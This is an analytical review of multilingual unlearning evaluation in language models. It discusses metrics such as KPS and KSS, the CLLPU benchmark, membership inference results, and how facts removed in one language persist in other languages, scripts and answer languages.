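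Multiplying KPS by the number of comparison languages gives a better idea of the risk. With NPO at 1%, the KPS from Russian to the other seven training languages was 0.18, so a fact forgotten in Russian was still accessible in an average of 7 × 0.18, or about 1.3, of the others. Those leaks could involve every forgotten fact, or as few as 18% of them if each was answered in all seven languages.

The share of facts that a model answers in at least one language would distinguish the two models, at 50% for model A and 100% for model B. This measure follows the same logic as a worst-language score but also detects when different facts leak in different languages. However, it is more sensitive to judging errors. If a judge accepts 2% of wrong answers in each of ten languages, and these errors are independent, about 18% of completely forgotten facts will seem to have leaked in at least one language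 (1 − 0.98¹⁰).

### Facts the model never knew

KPS also doesn't account for facts the model didn't know before unlearning. In the German and Spanish example, the model could still recall two of the eight facts in Spanish, a persistence of 0.25. If those were the only two it could recall in Spanish before unlearning, then unlearning removed nothing in Spanish, and the score is low only because the model already didn't know the other six in that language.

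This is a real possibility in held-out languages. Hwang and colleagues found in *μ²-Bench* that Qwen2.5 could answer only 24% to 43% of the forget-set questions in those languages before unlearning.

Missing knowledge affects KSS in the opposite way. If a model never learned most of the retained facts in a held-out language, those facts look forgotten too, so they are hard to separate from the forgotten ones however well the unlearning worked. For example, if a model has completely forgotten 38 facts but also fails on 60% of the 3,762 retained ones in every held-out language, KSS-ROC can't exceed 0.70 and KSS-PR would be about 0.02. These hypothetical scores are close to NPO's judge-based scores in Afrikaans and Spanish at 1%, where KSS-ROC was 0.66 and KSS-PR was 0.02.

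This may be why the two metrics disagree about the held-out languages in the Llama 3.1 results. For every method, KSS was worse in these languages than in the training languages, while KPS was better. Hwang and colleagues take the low KSS as evidence that unlearning is harder in held-out languages. That may well be true, but incomplete learning would produce the same pattern.

The paper acknowledges that its evidence on held-out languages is narrow, because Afrikaans and Spanish are both Indo-European, as are English, German, Russian, Bengali and Albanian, which were among the training languages. Facts and unlearning might spread differently to an unrelated language. The paper also notes that its main model has only eight billion parameters and that larger models may forget differently, and it calls for other metrics alongside KSS and KPS.

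*μ²-Bench* has more varied held-out languages, including Korean and Urdu. It doesn't report KPS, and it compares KSS with the score of a retain-only model:

normalised KSS = (KSS of the unlearned model − KSS of the retain-only model) / KSS of the retain-only model

This accounts for facts that are easy to guess, because the retain-only model can guess them too. But it doesn't account for missing knowledge, because only the retain-only model learned the retained facts directly in the held-out languages.

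Qwen2.5 shows how much this can distort the score. After unlearning two people with LingTea, it correctly answered only 4% of questions about them in the held-out languages, down from 27% and below random guessing. Yet the normalised KSS-PR based on the same judge's verdicts hardly changed, from 99.1% below the retain-only model to 98.4% below. The model probably couldn't answer most of the retained questions in those languages either.

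Both metrics could be corrected simply by including only the facts that the model could answer in the relevant language before unlearning. In the German and Spanish example, this would raise persistence from 2/8 to 2/2. It would also require larger forget sets, because fewer facts would count. If a model starts with 38 forget-set facts and knows a quarter of them in a held-out language, only nine or ten remain to be tested.

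## Measuring damage to retained knowledge and spread beyond the intended language

KSS and KPS give the best scores to a model that loses a fact in every language, and neither specifically measures damage to facts that resemble the forgotten ones. In *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Pengyang Shao and colleagues introduce CLLPU (Cross-Lingual and Language-Bound Protocol for LLM Unlearning), a benchmark that pairs each fact the model should forget with a similar one it should keep. It also tests whether a model can forget a fact in one language and keep it in the others.

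### Facts in matched pairs

Shao and colleagues started with 80 pairs of Wikipedia topics, such as Hurricane Helene and Hurricane Milton, or the opening and closing ceremonies of the 2024 Olympics. One topic in each pair supplies facts for the forget set, and the other supplies neighbour knowledge, which is closely related to the forgotten facts but should be retained. All the topics date from after the release of Llama 3.1 in July 2024, so the model is unlikely to have already contained facts about them.

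They drew 800 pairs of facts from these topics, matching the facts in each pair by type of relation and type of answer. For example, a model might have to forget Helene's death toll but remember Milton's. Each of the 1,600 facts has a main question and three rewordings, which makes 6,400 questions. Another 800 facts, which the model never trains on, have one question each and are used for membership inference. The questions are in ten languages (Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, English, French, German, Japanese, Spanish, Swahili and Thai), for a total of 72,000.

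The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the main questions in all ten languages. They then applied each unlearning method ten times, each time to a separate copy of this model, once with each language as the source. The six methods were gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO, SimNPO, and the BalDRO versions of NPO and SimNPO, which put extra weight on the facts the model has forgotten least. All except gradient ascent also trained the model on the neighbour facts, but only in the source language.

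### Forgetting everywhere or in one language

Shao and colleagues divide the 800 pairs into two settings. In the common-goal setting (500 pairs), the model should forget the target fact in every language. In the language-conditioned setting (300 pairs), it should forget the fact in one assigned language and still answer in the other nine. They assigned these languages for legal, cultural, diplomatic or similar reasons, but say the assignments are plausible examples, not legal judgments.

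They describe the one-language test as a stress test of how well a method controls the spread of forgetting. It can't test data deletion, because a model that still gives a fact in nine languages still has it. There is also no obvious retain-only model for comparison, since a model trained on the fact in nine languages might still give it in the tenth, while a model that never saw it would lack it in all ten. If the goal were privacy, passing this test would count as a failure. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, treat a fact that disappears in one language but comes back in another as evidence that the information is still accessible.

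Both tests use the same two averages. Let A(s,t) be the average score on the forget set when s is the source language and t is the evaluation language. With L languages,

Source = (1/L) · Σ A(s,s), summed over all s

Cross = 1/(L(L − 1)) · Σ A(s,t), summed over all pairs with t ≠ s

With ten languages, the Source score averages 10 results and the Cross score averages 90. Shao and colleagues calculate the same two averages for neighbour knowledge, where both should stay high.

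Here is an invented example with three languages. The numbers are the percentage of forget-set questions the model answers correctly, which was about 80% before unlearning.

| Unlearned in | Asked in English | Asked in Japanese | Asked in Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | 70 | 75 |
| Japanese | 65 | 5 | 80 |
| Swahili | 70 | 75 | 5 |

The Source score is 5 and the Cross score is 72.5. These scores are close to ideal if the model should forget each fact in one language only, but they show a clear failure if it should forget the facts in every language.

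In the one-language test, NPO was meant to remove facts only in English and leave them intact in the other nine languages. According to a language-model judge, correct answers fell from 92% to 10% in English and from an average of 85% to 11% in the other languages. Neighbour knowledge mostly survived, at 81% in English and 74% elsewhere. This would have been a good result if the goal had been to forget the facts in every language.

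### Is the forgetting incomplete?

Shao and colleagues found that every method left a higher forget-set score in the other languages than in the source language, and they conclude that forgetting "remains incomplete" when the model should forget in every language. These are the average ROUGE-L scores (here an F1 score, combining recall and precision) and the accuracy on Belebele, a general reading test described below.

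| Forgetting everywhere | Forget set, Source | Forget set, Cross | Neighbours, Source | Neighbours, Cross | Belebele |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.766 | 0.766 | 0.763 | 0.763 | 0.809 |
| Retain-only model | 0.208 | 0.208 | 0.763 | 0.763 | 0.806 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.019 | 0.044 | 0.020 | 0.047 | 0.560 |
| Gradient difference | 0.074 | 0.144 | 0.231 | 0.214 | 0.719 |
| NPO | 0.081 | 0.111 | 0.739 | 0.391 | 0.567 |
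| SimNPO | 0.147 | 0.164 | 0.779 | 0.433 | 0.611 |
| BalDRO-NPO | 0.072 | 0.090 | 0.742 | 0.355 | 0.531 |
| BalDRO-SimNPO | 0.146 | 0.149 | 0.778 | 0.412 | 0.606 |

Every method's Cross score on the forget set is below the retain-only model's score of 0.208. All six methods also score below the retain-only model on exact match and embedding similarity. When English was the source language, the judge marked at most 9% of forget-set answers in the other languages as correct, compared with 13% for the retain-only model. The share of the ROUGE-L score removed in the other languages ranges from 108% to 129%, so on average all six methods removed too much. Their Cross scores are closer to the retain-only model's than their Source scores are.

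Forgetting is therefore incomplete on average only if the target is zero. The literature is inconsistent about the target. *SoK* (2025) defines the ideal unlearned model as one retrained without the forget set. *ReLearn* (2025) requires that the model not give the forgotten answers, but also that it ideally behave exactly like a retrained model. These two requirements conflict if the retrained model gets some of the answers right, as it does here, probably by guessing.

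A target score of zero makes sense when the aim is to prevent a particular output, wherever the model got it from. For removing someone's data, the retain-only model's score is a better target, because a lucky guess by a model that never saw the data reveals nothing about what was in it. Scoring below that model can reveal information. If a question has two possible answers and a model always gives the wrong one, anyone who notices can work out the right one.

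An average below the retain-only score doesn't rule out leaks, because too much forgetting in most language pairs can hide too little in a few. Gradient ascent, for example, reduced the forget-set score to nearly zero in every language when the source language was English or Japanese, but when the source was Arabic, the score in the other nine languages averaged 0.221. For the overall Cross score to be 0.044, the other nine source languages must have averaged only about 0.024, so Arabic contributed about half of the total. Counting how many of the 90 language pairs score above the retain-only model in the same evaluation language would be more informative than the average.

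How far unlearning spreads between two languages also depends on the direction. With gradient difference, the forget-set ROUGE-L score in English was 0.519 after unlearning in Bengali, but the score in Bengali was only 0.009 after unlearning in English. Shao and colleagues quote these figures without stating the goal of unlearning. If the model was supposed to forget in every language, 0.519 is a serious failure, about two and a half times the retain-only average. If it was supposed to forget only in Bengali, the same score is a partial success, and the two directions involve different facts. Either way, this pair adds less than 0.006 to the Cross score.

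### Keeping the forgetting in one language

None of the six methods came close to confining forgetting to one language. Ideally, the Cross score on the forget set would have stayed at about 0.807.

| Forgetting in one language | Forget set, Source | Forget set, Cross | Neighbours, Source | Neighbours, Cross | Belebele |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.824 | 0.807 | 0.827 | 0.802 | 0.809 |
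| Gradient ascent | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.078 | 0.157 | 0.787 |
| Gradient difference | 0.050 | 0.179 | 0.278 | 0.279 | 0.651 |
| NPO | 0.038 | 0.097 | 0.761 | 0.327 | 0.637 |
| SimNPO | 0.098 | 0.152 | 0.807 | 0.346 | 0.651 |
| BalDRO-NPO | 0.038 | 0.107 | 0.781 | 0.345 | 0.669 |
| BalDRO-SimNPO | 0.082 | 0.146 | 0.798 | 0.336 | 0.643 |

Confining forgetting to one language may still be possible. In their translated TOFU experiments, Lizzo and Heck split the part of the weights that held the forget-set facts into a component shared across languages and smaller components specific to each language. Removing the shared component made the model forget in all languages, while removing one language's component caused strong forgetting in that language and little or none in the others, with a modest loss of utility. CLLPU didn't include this method, and Lizzo and Heck didn't test closely matched neighbour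 facts, so we don't know how precise the removal was.

CLLPU's one-language test also provides limited evidence about any single language. It divides 30 topic pairs among ten languages, an average of three pairs each, and results varied a lot by topic. In a separate analysis of nine pairs, gradient difference had an average Cross score of 0.093 on the forget set, with a standard deviation of 0.131. Differences between source languages could therefore be due to their topics. But topic differences are unlikely to explain the overall failure, because all six methods had Cross scores far below 0.807.

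### Damage to neighbour knowledge

When the goal was to forget in every language, NPO seemed to preserve neighbour knowledge well in the source language, where ROUGE-L fell only from 0.763 to 0.739. In the other nine languages, ROUGE-L fell to 0.391. A developer who unlearned in one language and checked only that language would miss most of the damage.

The most likely reason is that the extra training on neighbour facts, meant to protect them, was only in the source language. Unlearning spread to the other languages, but much of the protection didn't. In the one-language test, NPO with Arabic as the source had a neighbour score of 0.596 in Arabic and an average of 0.030 in the other languages.

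Some of the gap may come from how the researchers selected the models. They tried between 3 and 24 setting combinations for each method and source language, then chose among the saved checkpoints by their forget-set and neighbour scores in the source language, without a separate validation set. The Source scores are therefore the best of several attempts on the facts used for evaluation, while the Cross scores played no part in the selection.

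ROUGE-L may also exaggerate the loss if the model answered some questions correctly in the wrong language, and CLLPU doesn't measure language confusion. The judge's results suggest that the damage is real but perhaps smaller. After NPO in English, the judge marked 60% of neighbour answers in the other languages as correct, down from 77%. The two metrics' results aren't directly comparable, because the ROUGE-L figure averages ten source languages and the judge's covers only English.

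Rewording the forget-set questions raised the average score by at most 1.6 percentage points, so it rarely brought back a forgotten fact. Rewording mattered more for neighbour knowledge, where scores on the main questions and the rewordings differed by up to 20.7 points in the source language. Testing only the questions used in training can therefore make a model seem to have kept more knowledge than it has.

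*What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) also found that the retained examples closest to the forget set in the model's internal representations lost the most ROUGE-L after unlearning. A randomly chosen retain set may contain few such examples, so its average score can remain high despite this damage.

### What a reading test misses

*The Belebele Benchmark* (Bandarkar, Liang and colleagues, 2023) introduces a reading test in 122 language variants. The test has 900 questions, each with a short passage and four possible answers. The questions are written so that a reader needs only the passage to answer them. Shao and colleagues used the test in their ten languages to measure general multilingual ability.

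Belebele can miss damage to neighbour knowledge, as gradient ascent showed in the one-language test. Belebele accuracy fell only from 0.809 to 0.787, the best result of the six methods, but neighbour knowledge fell from 0.827 to 0.078 in the source language and from 0.802 to 0.157 in the other languages, the worst result of the six. When English was the source language, the judge also found that the share of correct answers on neighbour knowledge in English fell from 89% to 15%.

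A model can lose its knowledge of the closing ceremony and still answer questions about a passage that contains all the information it needs. The scorer takes the option label with the highest probability, so a model that can no longer write a sensible answer might still do well.

Neighbour knowledge can't replace a general test, however. In the same experiment, NPO kept a neighbour score of 0.761 in the source language, but its Belebele accuracy fell to 0.637. That is 79% of the original accuracy, but random guessing would already score 0.25. Measured from that level, the model kept only 69% of its original advantage:

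(0.637 − 0.25) / (0.809 − 0.25) = 0.69

English-language studies have found that other general tests can also miss damage caused by unlearning. *RA²* (2026) found that some models that had unlearned dangerous knowledge kept their scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, but failed at the same harmless tasks when the prompt mentioned something close to the removed subject. *PreUnlearn* (2026) cites earlier evidence that MMLU and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, can miss such damage.

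### Why a similarity of 0.5 may not be a leak

CLLPU also uses an embedding model to compare each reply with the reference answer. The model turns each text into a vector, and texts with related meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The embedding model handles many languages, so this score should be less sensitive than ROUGE-L to the language of the reply.

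Its weakness is that a wrong answer can still be similar to the right one. If a model is asked when Hurricane Helene made landfall and gives Milton's date, the answer is wrong, but the two dates look similar. When the goal was to forget everywhere, the correct answers to paired forget-set and neighbour questions had an average similarity of 0.48 to 0.50, although they state different facts.

The retain-only model scored 0.57. Averaged over all ten languages, the judge marked about 13% of its forget-set answers as correct. If those had a similarity of 1 and the rest were as close to the reference as a neighbour's answer, at about 0.49, the expected average would be

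0.13 × 1 + 0.87 × 0.49 = 0.56

A model that gives plausible wrong answers should therefore score around 0.5. SimNPO's Cross score of 0.55 on the forget set is not evidence of a leak, although it could look like one if the target were zero.

Shao and colleagues explain this problem, but in an appendix they also interpret the remaining similarity as a sign that the forgotten facts may still be partly accessible. The averages don't support this interpretation when the goal is to forget everywhere, because all six methods score below the retain-only model. A more useful test would check whether each reply is closer to the correct answer or to the answer for its matched neighbour.

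### Membership inference in ten languages

For each source language, Shao and colleagues tested whether an attacker could distinguish the forget-set questions from questions about the 800 facts the model had never trained on. Four attacks gave broadly similar results. The table shows the AUC for the loss-based attack, averaged over the ten source languages, when the goal was to forget in every language. The last column shows the AUC if the attacker reverses the ranking whenever the original AUC is below 0.5.

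| Model | AUC | AUC with the better ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.971 | 0.971 |
| Retain-only model | 0.463 | 0.537 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.503 | 0.503 |
| Gradient difference | 0.325 | 0.675 |
| NPO | 0.198 | 0.802 |
| SimNPO | 0.416 | 0.584 |
| BalDRO-NPO | 0.163 | 0.837 |
| BalDRO-SimNPO | 0.418 | 0.582 |

An attacker can still pick out the forget set after NPO, because a random forget-set fact scores as less familiar than a random unseen fact about 80% of the time. NPO's AUC of 0.198 is therefore not evidence of excellent privacy, even though the attack does much worse than guessing.

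Lee and colleagues' PrivLeak score would also show that NPO had removed too much, but the sign depends on the direction of the AUC. NPO scores (0.198 − 0.463)/0.463, or −57%, with CLLPU's direction, and (0.802 − 0.537)/0.537, or +49%, with the reversed direction that Lee and colleagues use. Comparing PrivLeak scores across papers therefore requires checking which direction each one used.

Gradient ascent achieved almost the ideal AUC, but it also reduced neighbour knowledge to 0.020. Like forget quality, AUC can give a broken model a good score, because such a model may assign equally low probabilities to the correct answers to all the questions.

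Averaging over source languages can also hide problems. If the AUC is 0.9 for one source language and 0.1 for another, the average is the ideal 0.5, even though the attacker can separate the two groups well in both. Averaging each language's distance from the retain-only model would prevent these errors from cancelling out. CLLPU runs the attack only in the source language. The model learned the facts in ten languages, so after unlearning in English, an attack in French might still detect that it was trained on them.

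In the one-language test, the AUC for the loss attack ranged from 0.152 to 0.387. Shao and colleagues also treat 0.5 as the target here, but the right value is less clear. If a model is supposed to keep a fact in nine languages, some familiarity with it in the tenth may be unavoidable.

These attacks don't work in every experiment. *EvoMU* (2026) warns that results from Min-K%, an attack based on the least likely tokens in a text, can change considerably with the choice of test data. In *PrivUn* (2026), Min-K% had an AUC of 0.436 before unlearning and 0.424 afterwards, so it couldn't detect any change. In CLLPU, it scored 0.968 before unlearning and 0.467 for the retain-only model, so there it does detect training on the forget set. *PrivUn* also argues that membership is the wrong test when the concern is whether someone can extract a person's details, because recognising that a record was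 in the training data is different from getting the model to reveal it.

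## Testing 174 languages: residual access by query, answer and script

Most tests of multilingual unlearning cover between five and a dozen languages. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) covers 174 combinations of language and script. Its benchmark, the Cross-lingual Unlearning Tensor, has five dimensions: the language in which the model learned a fact, the source language of the unlearning, the language of the question, the language of the answer, and the wording of the question.

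The facts come from TOFU and from LUME, a benchmark of short novels and of real and invented biographies. Of the 174 combinations, 101 involve languages with little text for models to train on. The English questions are also reworded in up to 25 ways, such as by changing the word order or replacing a word with a synonym.

Skow and colleagues fine-tuned three small models: Tiny Aya, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2 3B. They trained 81 versions on the facts in one language each (27 languages per model) and 22 on the facts in three to six languages, along with a matching retain-only model for each of the 103. They then applied SimNPO, gradient difference and RMU separately to each of the 81 single-language versions, which gave 243 unlearned models. They made another 44 from versions of Tiny Aya trained on the facts in three languages, for a total of 287.

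The researchers call each pair of question and answer languages a route. There are 174², or 30,276, possible routes for each model, so they scored only some of them. For a model that learned the facts in Turkish, they combined Turkish questions with answers in every language, and Turkish answers with questions in every language. They did the same with English in place of Turkish, and also tested every other language with both the question and answer in that language.

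### Residual access

The score for a route is the average length-normalised probability of the correct answers. Let p_FT be this average for the fine-tuned model before unlearning, p_O for the retain-only model, and p_U for the unlearned model. Learning the forget set added p_FT − p_O to the score, and after unlearning p_U − p_O of that is left. Residual access is the second quantity divided by the first:

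R = (p_U − p_O) / (p_FT − p_O)

Suppose the fine-tuned model scores 0.80, the retain-only model 0.10 and the unlearned model 0.24. Then R = 0.14/0.70 = 0.2, so a fifth of the access is left. R is one minus the share removed, and it is negative if unlearning pushes the score below that of the retain-only model.

Like the share removed, R becomes unstable when the model had little to forget. If the fine-tuned model scores 0.12 and the retain-only model 0.11, an unlearned model that scores 0.13 has an R of 2, which would indicate twice the original access. One that scores 0.10 has an R of −1, which would indicate too much forgetting, although the two scores differ by only 0.03 in probability.

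Skow and colleagues therefore include a route in their language rankings only if the fine-tuned model scores at least 0.10 and beats the retain-only model by at least 0.05. This filter removes the worst cases, but when the gap is only 0.05, an error of 0.01 still changes R by 0.2. The filter also leaves fewer languages to rank. When the question and answer are both in another language, only 36 to 117 of the 173 other languages pass, depending on the model and the language in which it learned the facts.

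### Stopping at equal forgetting

Suppose one method removes 60% of the access in English and 30% in Hindi, and another removes 99% in English and 60% in Hindi. The second may remove more in Hindi because it trained for longer, rather than because it transfers better. The first might have given the same result with more training.

Skow and colleagues therefore compare methods only once they have produced about equal forgetting in the source languages. They save the model frequently and use the first version that has lost at least 95% of its access on average across the source languages and at least 90% in each. If the losses in three source languages are 99%, 97% and 89%, the average is 95%, but training continues because one language is below 90%.

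In *Knowledge Beyond Language*, Hwang and colleagues instead matched methods on how much they damaged the model and compared how much they made it forget. Matching on forgetting suits a question about transfer between languages, but the damage can then vary, so forgetting can spread to other languages partly because the method harms the model.

### How far unlearning spreads

The next table covers models that learned and unlearned the facts in the same language. The first three numeric columns give the average percentage of access removed.

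| Method | Question and answer in the language of learning | Question in another language, answer in the language of learning | Both in another language | Other languages with at least 90% removed | Access left in the worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 97.2 | 91.0 | 81.8 | 30% | 49% |
| Gradient difference | 99.7 | 96.4 | 110.5 | 71% | 26% |
| RMU | 100.2 | 91.1 | 63.5 | 18% | 75% |

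RMU matched the retain-only model in the language of learning, but left three quarters of the access in the worst language. Gradient difference reached the most languages, but its average of 110.5% means that it often removed too much, and the languages where it did so also count towards the 71%. In *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, gradient difference destroyed most of the neighbour knowledge, so some of its reach here may also be damage. It still left 26% of the access in the worst language, which can't be seen from the average.

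The worst language depends on the method. For RMU it was Russian in 27 of 70 models and English in another ten, so a developer who uses RMU has good reason to test Russian. For SimNPO the worst language varied more. Kannada was worst most often, in five models, all of them Llama, followed by North Levantine Arabic and Kamba with four each. A short fixed list of difficult languages would therefore miss many of SimNPO's failures.

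Languages that gained the most access when the model learned the facts also tended to lose the most during unlearning. With answers in the language of learning, the typical rank correlation between gain and loss was between 0.86 and 0.99. But a language that loses more access may still keep a larger share of what it gained. If one language gains 0.40 and loses 0.30 while another gains 0.10 and loses 0.09, the ranks agree perfectly, but the first keeps 25% of its gain and the second only 10%. Skow and colleagues add that the gain and the loss are both calculated from the fine-tuned model's score, which raises the correlation.

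The results are least certain for the rarest languages. GPT-5.2 translated the dataset, and the researchers relied on automatic checks of the translations. In 19 languages, more than half of the question-answer pairs failed a check in which another system translated them back into English. The researchers barred a language from training only if it did poorly on at least two checks, which excluded four languages. The models are also weak in many of these languages. On the Belebele reading test, where guessing would score 25%, Llama scored 25% to 27% in Igbo, Shona and Somali.

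### Script and wording

Hindi speakers can write Hindi in its native Devanagari script or in Latin letters (romanised). Skow and colleagues unlearned facts with Hindi questions in one script and tested the model in the other, always keeping the answers in Devanagari. Their printed example is a question about which genre an invented author, Kalkidan Abera, mainly writes in. After unlearning with romanised questions, the probability of the right answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001 when the question was romanised, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 when it was in Devanagari.

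That is a single question, but a test on 318 facts found the same effect in both directions. Unlearning raised the negative log-probability of the answer more when the test used the same script as the unlearning than when the scripts differed. The difference was 6.05 under SimNPO and 8.26 under RMU, equivalent to probability ratios of about 420 and 3,900. All 16 runs used 100 training updates instead of stopping at equal forgetting, so the size of the effect may depend on how long the models trained.

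The answer was the same text in both cases, so the model could still write it but had learned not to give it when the question took a particular form. The result may not apply to romanised Hindi as people type it, though. The example begins "Mujhē batāiē", a formal transliteration with marks on the long vowels, whereas someone typing on a phone would more likely write "mujhe bataiye".

Wording also matters within English. After unlearning, the right answer had a probability of 0.827 when the prompt was "Tell me the full name of the author born in Baku" (followed by the country and date) and 0.621 when it was a question with the date before the place. To compare types of rewording, Skow and colleagues counted how often each type gave the right answer a higher probability than another rewording of the same question. Versions that changed a modal verb, such as "can" or "could", ranked first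 in all three models, winning 68% of comparisons after unlearning with SimNPO.

But these versions already had a 78% win rate before unlearning, so they seem to make facts easier to retrieve in general instead of undoing the unlearning. They also covered only 28 questions. Versions that rearranged the clauses are better candidates for a loophole, because their win rate rose from 54.5% to 58.8%.

*Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* found that rewording rarely brought back a forgotten fact. The two results are compatible, because a win rate counts any difference in probability, even one too small to change the model's reply. The methods in that study also pushed most scores below the retain-only level, which left few facts for a rewording to bring back.

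### Probability and generated text

Every Tensor result so far depends on the probability of a fixed reference answer, but a user sees the text that the model writes. Skow and colleagues therefore also tested replies from models that had learned TOFU in English, Arabic, Japanese, Russian, Spanish and Chinese and then unlearned part of it in three of those languages. A language-model judge split each reference answer into separate facts and checked the reply for each one. Depending on the model and the source languages, 47% to 57% of replies to forget-set questions disclosed at least part of a fact, and 25% to 32% disclosed all the facts.

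These averages cover all six languages, including the three used for unlearning. For three settings, the paper also gives the average over the held-out languages alone, so readers can calculate the average for the source languages by subtraction.

| Model and source languages | Any disclosure, source | Any disclosure, held-out | Full disclosure, source | Full disclosure, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
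| Qwen: English, Arabic, Japanese | 51% | 63% | 27% | 41% |
| Llama: English, Arabic, Japanese | 47% | 68% | 21% | 43% |
| Qwen: English, Arabic, Chinese | 57% | 64% | 30% | 39% |

These models had lost at least 95% of their access in the source languages as measured by probability, but 21% to 30% of their replies in those languages still disclosed everything.

The difference between source and held-out languages also looks larger when measured by probability than by the share of replies that disclosed something. In the source languages, R averaged at most 0.05 under the stopping rule. In the held-out languages, it averaged 0.42 for Qwen over all possible choices of three source languages. But in the first row of the table, the share of replies that disclosed something rises only from 51% to 63%.

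The measures can give different results because probability depends on the wording of the reference. Suppose the reference is "Her father is a florist and her mother develops games", and the model replies, "Dad sold flowers." The model may assign the reference sentence a tiny probability, but the judge correctly finds half of the secret in the reply.

Some of these disclosures may be guesses, and Skow and colleagues don't report a retain-only model's rate for comparison. The judge may also undercount disclosures. In a check on 192 facts, it found at least some disclosure 11 percentage points less often than a human rater did, and full disclosure 4 points less often. The check used one rater and replies from a smaller Llama model, so it is too limited to correct the figures in the table.

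### The language of the answer

Three studies changed the language of the answer separately from the language of the question, and their results seem to conflict.

| | Skow and colleagues | Xiang and colleagues | *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts learned in | One language | One language | Ten languages |
| Models tested | Before and after unlearning | Apparently before unlearning | After unlearning |
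| How the answer language changes | The scorer supplies an answer in the chosen language | The prompt asks for an answer in the language of learning | The prompt asks for an answer in a language other than the question's |
| Measure | Probability | Entailment score | ROUGE-L |
| Result | Answers in the language of learning gain far more access | Scores rise by 5 to 61 points | Score falls from 0.066 to 0.024 |

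Xiang and colleagues added a sentence such as "You must only answer this question in English" to questions in other languages. Their Qwen model, which had learned the facts in English, gained 61 points on German questions when told to answer in English. The smallest gain was 5 points, for a model that had learned the facts in German and was asked in Russian. These gains support their suspicion that the model stores facts in a form shared across languages.

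The same pattern appears in the Tensor. When the question was in a different language from the one the fact was learned in, fine-tuning raised the probability of the right answer by 0.47 if the answer was in the language of learning, but by only 0.09 if it was in the question's language. The scorer supplies the answer, so the model doesn't have to choose a language. The result therefore shows that the model can access the fact from the question, but not that it would give the answer to a user who asked.

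In *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, the model had learned every fact in all ten languages. It had therefore already learned to express the answer in the language of the question, so switching to another answer language made this no easier and added an unusual instruction that was harder to follow. Scores on retained facts also fell, which fits this explanation. The number of languages in which the models learned the facts could therefore explain much of the disagreement.

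It can't account for all of it, because the studies tested models at different stages. Xiang and colleagues' gains show how much changing the answer language can bring out before unlearning, but the models in *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* had already unlearned the facts. Even without the switch, they scored far below the retain-only model, so changing the language could hardly have exposed much. A few language pairs did score high, including Arabic questions with Thai answers and Spanish questions with Japanese answers.

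After unlearning in the language of learning, the Tensor's models lost 91% to 96% of their access on routes with answers in that language. Telling a model to answer in the language of learning may therefore recover fewer of the facts once unlearning has targeted that language. The risk is greater when unlearning used a different language, as with the Qwen model that learned the facts in Chinese and kept them after unlearning in other languages.

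To separate these explanations, researchers could teach a model some facts in one language and other facts in ten languages, unlearn both groups, and request answers in each language. They would need to score the answers by meaning and compare them with those of a model trained only on the retained data. None of the three studies ran this experiment.

### Choosing the source languages

A developer could try to close these routes by unlearning in every language, but would have to translate each removal request into all of them. Skow and colleagues also argue that this approach does more damage. They compared unlearning with one, three and six source languages in models that had learned the facts in six languages.

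| Source languages | Full disclosure, forget set | Gibberish, forget set | Fall in probability of retained answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 55% | 3% | 0.129 |
| Best three | 20% | 13% | 0.105 |
| All six | 14% | 17% | 0.130 |

The evidence that unlearning in more languages does extra damage is modest. Most of the increase in gibberish came from going from one language to three, and using all six harmed retained answers no more than using English alone. The researchers also picked the best three after seeing the results. The stronger reason to use fewer languages is that it takes fewer resources, particularly for a model that serves more than six.

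Their method for choosing a limited number of source languages, COVER, relies on how similarly the model represents the same content in different languages. It needs only harmless examples from the retain set, with translations, and no forget-set examples in the held-out languages. It has three steps:

1. For each example, measure how similar the model's internal representation in a possible source language is to that of its translation in another language. Subtract the similarity to the closest wrong example in that other language. If the translation scores 0.80 and the closest wrong example 0.65, the margin is 0.15.
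2. Average the margins for each pair of languages. For a given set of source languages, give each held-out language the highest margin that any of the sources has with it.
3. Average these highest margins over the held-out languages, and choose the set with the highest result.

Suppose the sources are English, Arabic and Japanese. The highest margins are 0.15 for Russian and 0.20 for Spanish, both from English, and 0.16 for Chinese, from Japanese. The set scores 0.17. Replacing Japanese with a language similar to English would add little because English already covers the same languages, and it would remove the best source for Chinese.

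These steps describe the simpler version, fixed coverage. The full version replaces the average with a formula that weighs six features of the set, such as the margin of the worst-covered language. Skow and colleagues fitted the formula to the results of 180 earlier source sets, each averaged over five training runs. A developer who reuses it doesn't need to repeat those 900 runs.

The languages that work best alone can make a poor set. English was the best single source in eight of nine combinations of model and language group. But in one series of runs with the six languages from the disclosure test, the worst set of three for both Tiny Aya and Qwen was English, Spanish and Chinese, and the best was Arabic, Japanese and Spanish.

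The next table shows residual access in the held-out languages for two new forget sets, A and B. The models had learned the facts in English, Arabic, Hausa, Hindi, Nepali and Swahili. "Random" is the average over all 20 possible combinations of three sources. "Earlier best" reuses the three sources that had worked best on a previous forget set.

| Model and forget set | Random | Earlier best | COVER | COVER's reduction from random |
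|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Aya, A | 39% | 32% | 29% | 27% |
| Tiny Aya, B | 37% | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| Qwen, A | 50% | 44% | 43% | 13% |
| Qwen, B | 47% | 43% | 41% | 13% |
| Llama, A | 49% | 37% | 45% | 8% |
| Llama, B | 50% | 42% | 42% | 15% |

Before rounding, the reductions run from 7.8% to 27.3%. COVER improves on a random choice, but it still leaves 27% to 45% of the access in the held-out languages. On Llama's forget set A, reusing the earlier best set worked much better. COVER's average gain there was 3.8 points, smaller than its standard deviation of 6.9 points over five runs.

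Here, the learned formula selected the same languages as fixed coverage for Tiny Aya and Qwen, and only slightly better ones for Llama. It did much better for unlearning LUME documents from Qwen, reducing residual access by 21.3%, compared with 3.9% for fixed coverage. That test had one forget set and two runs.

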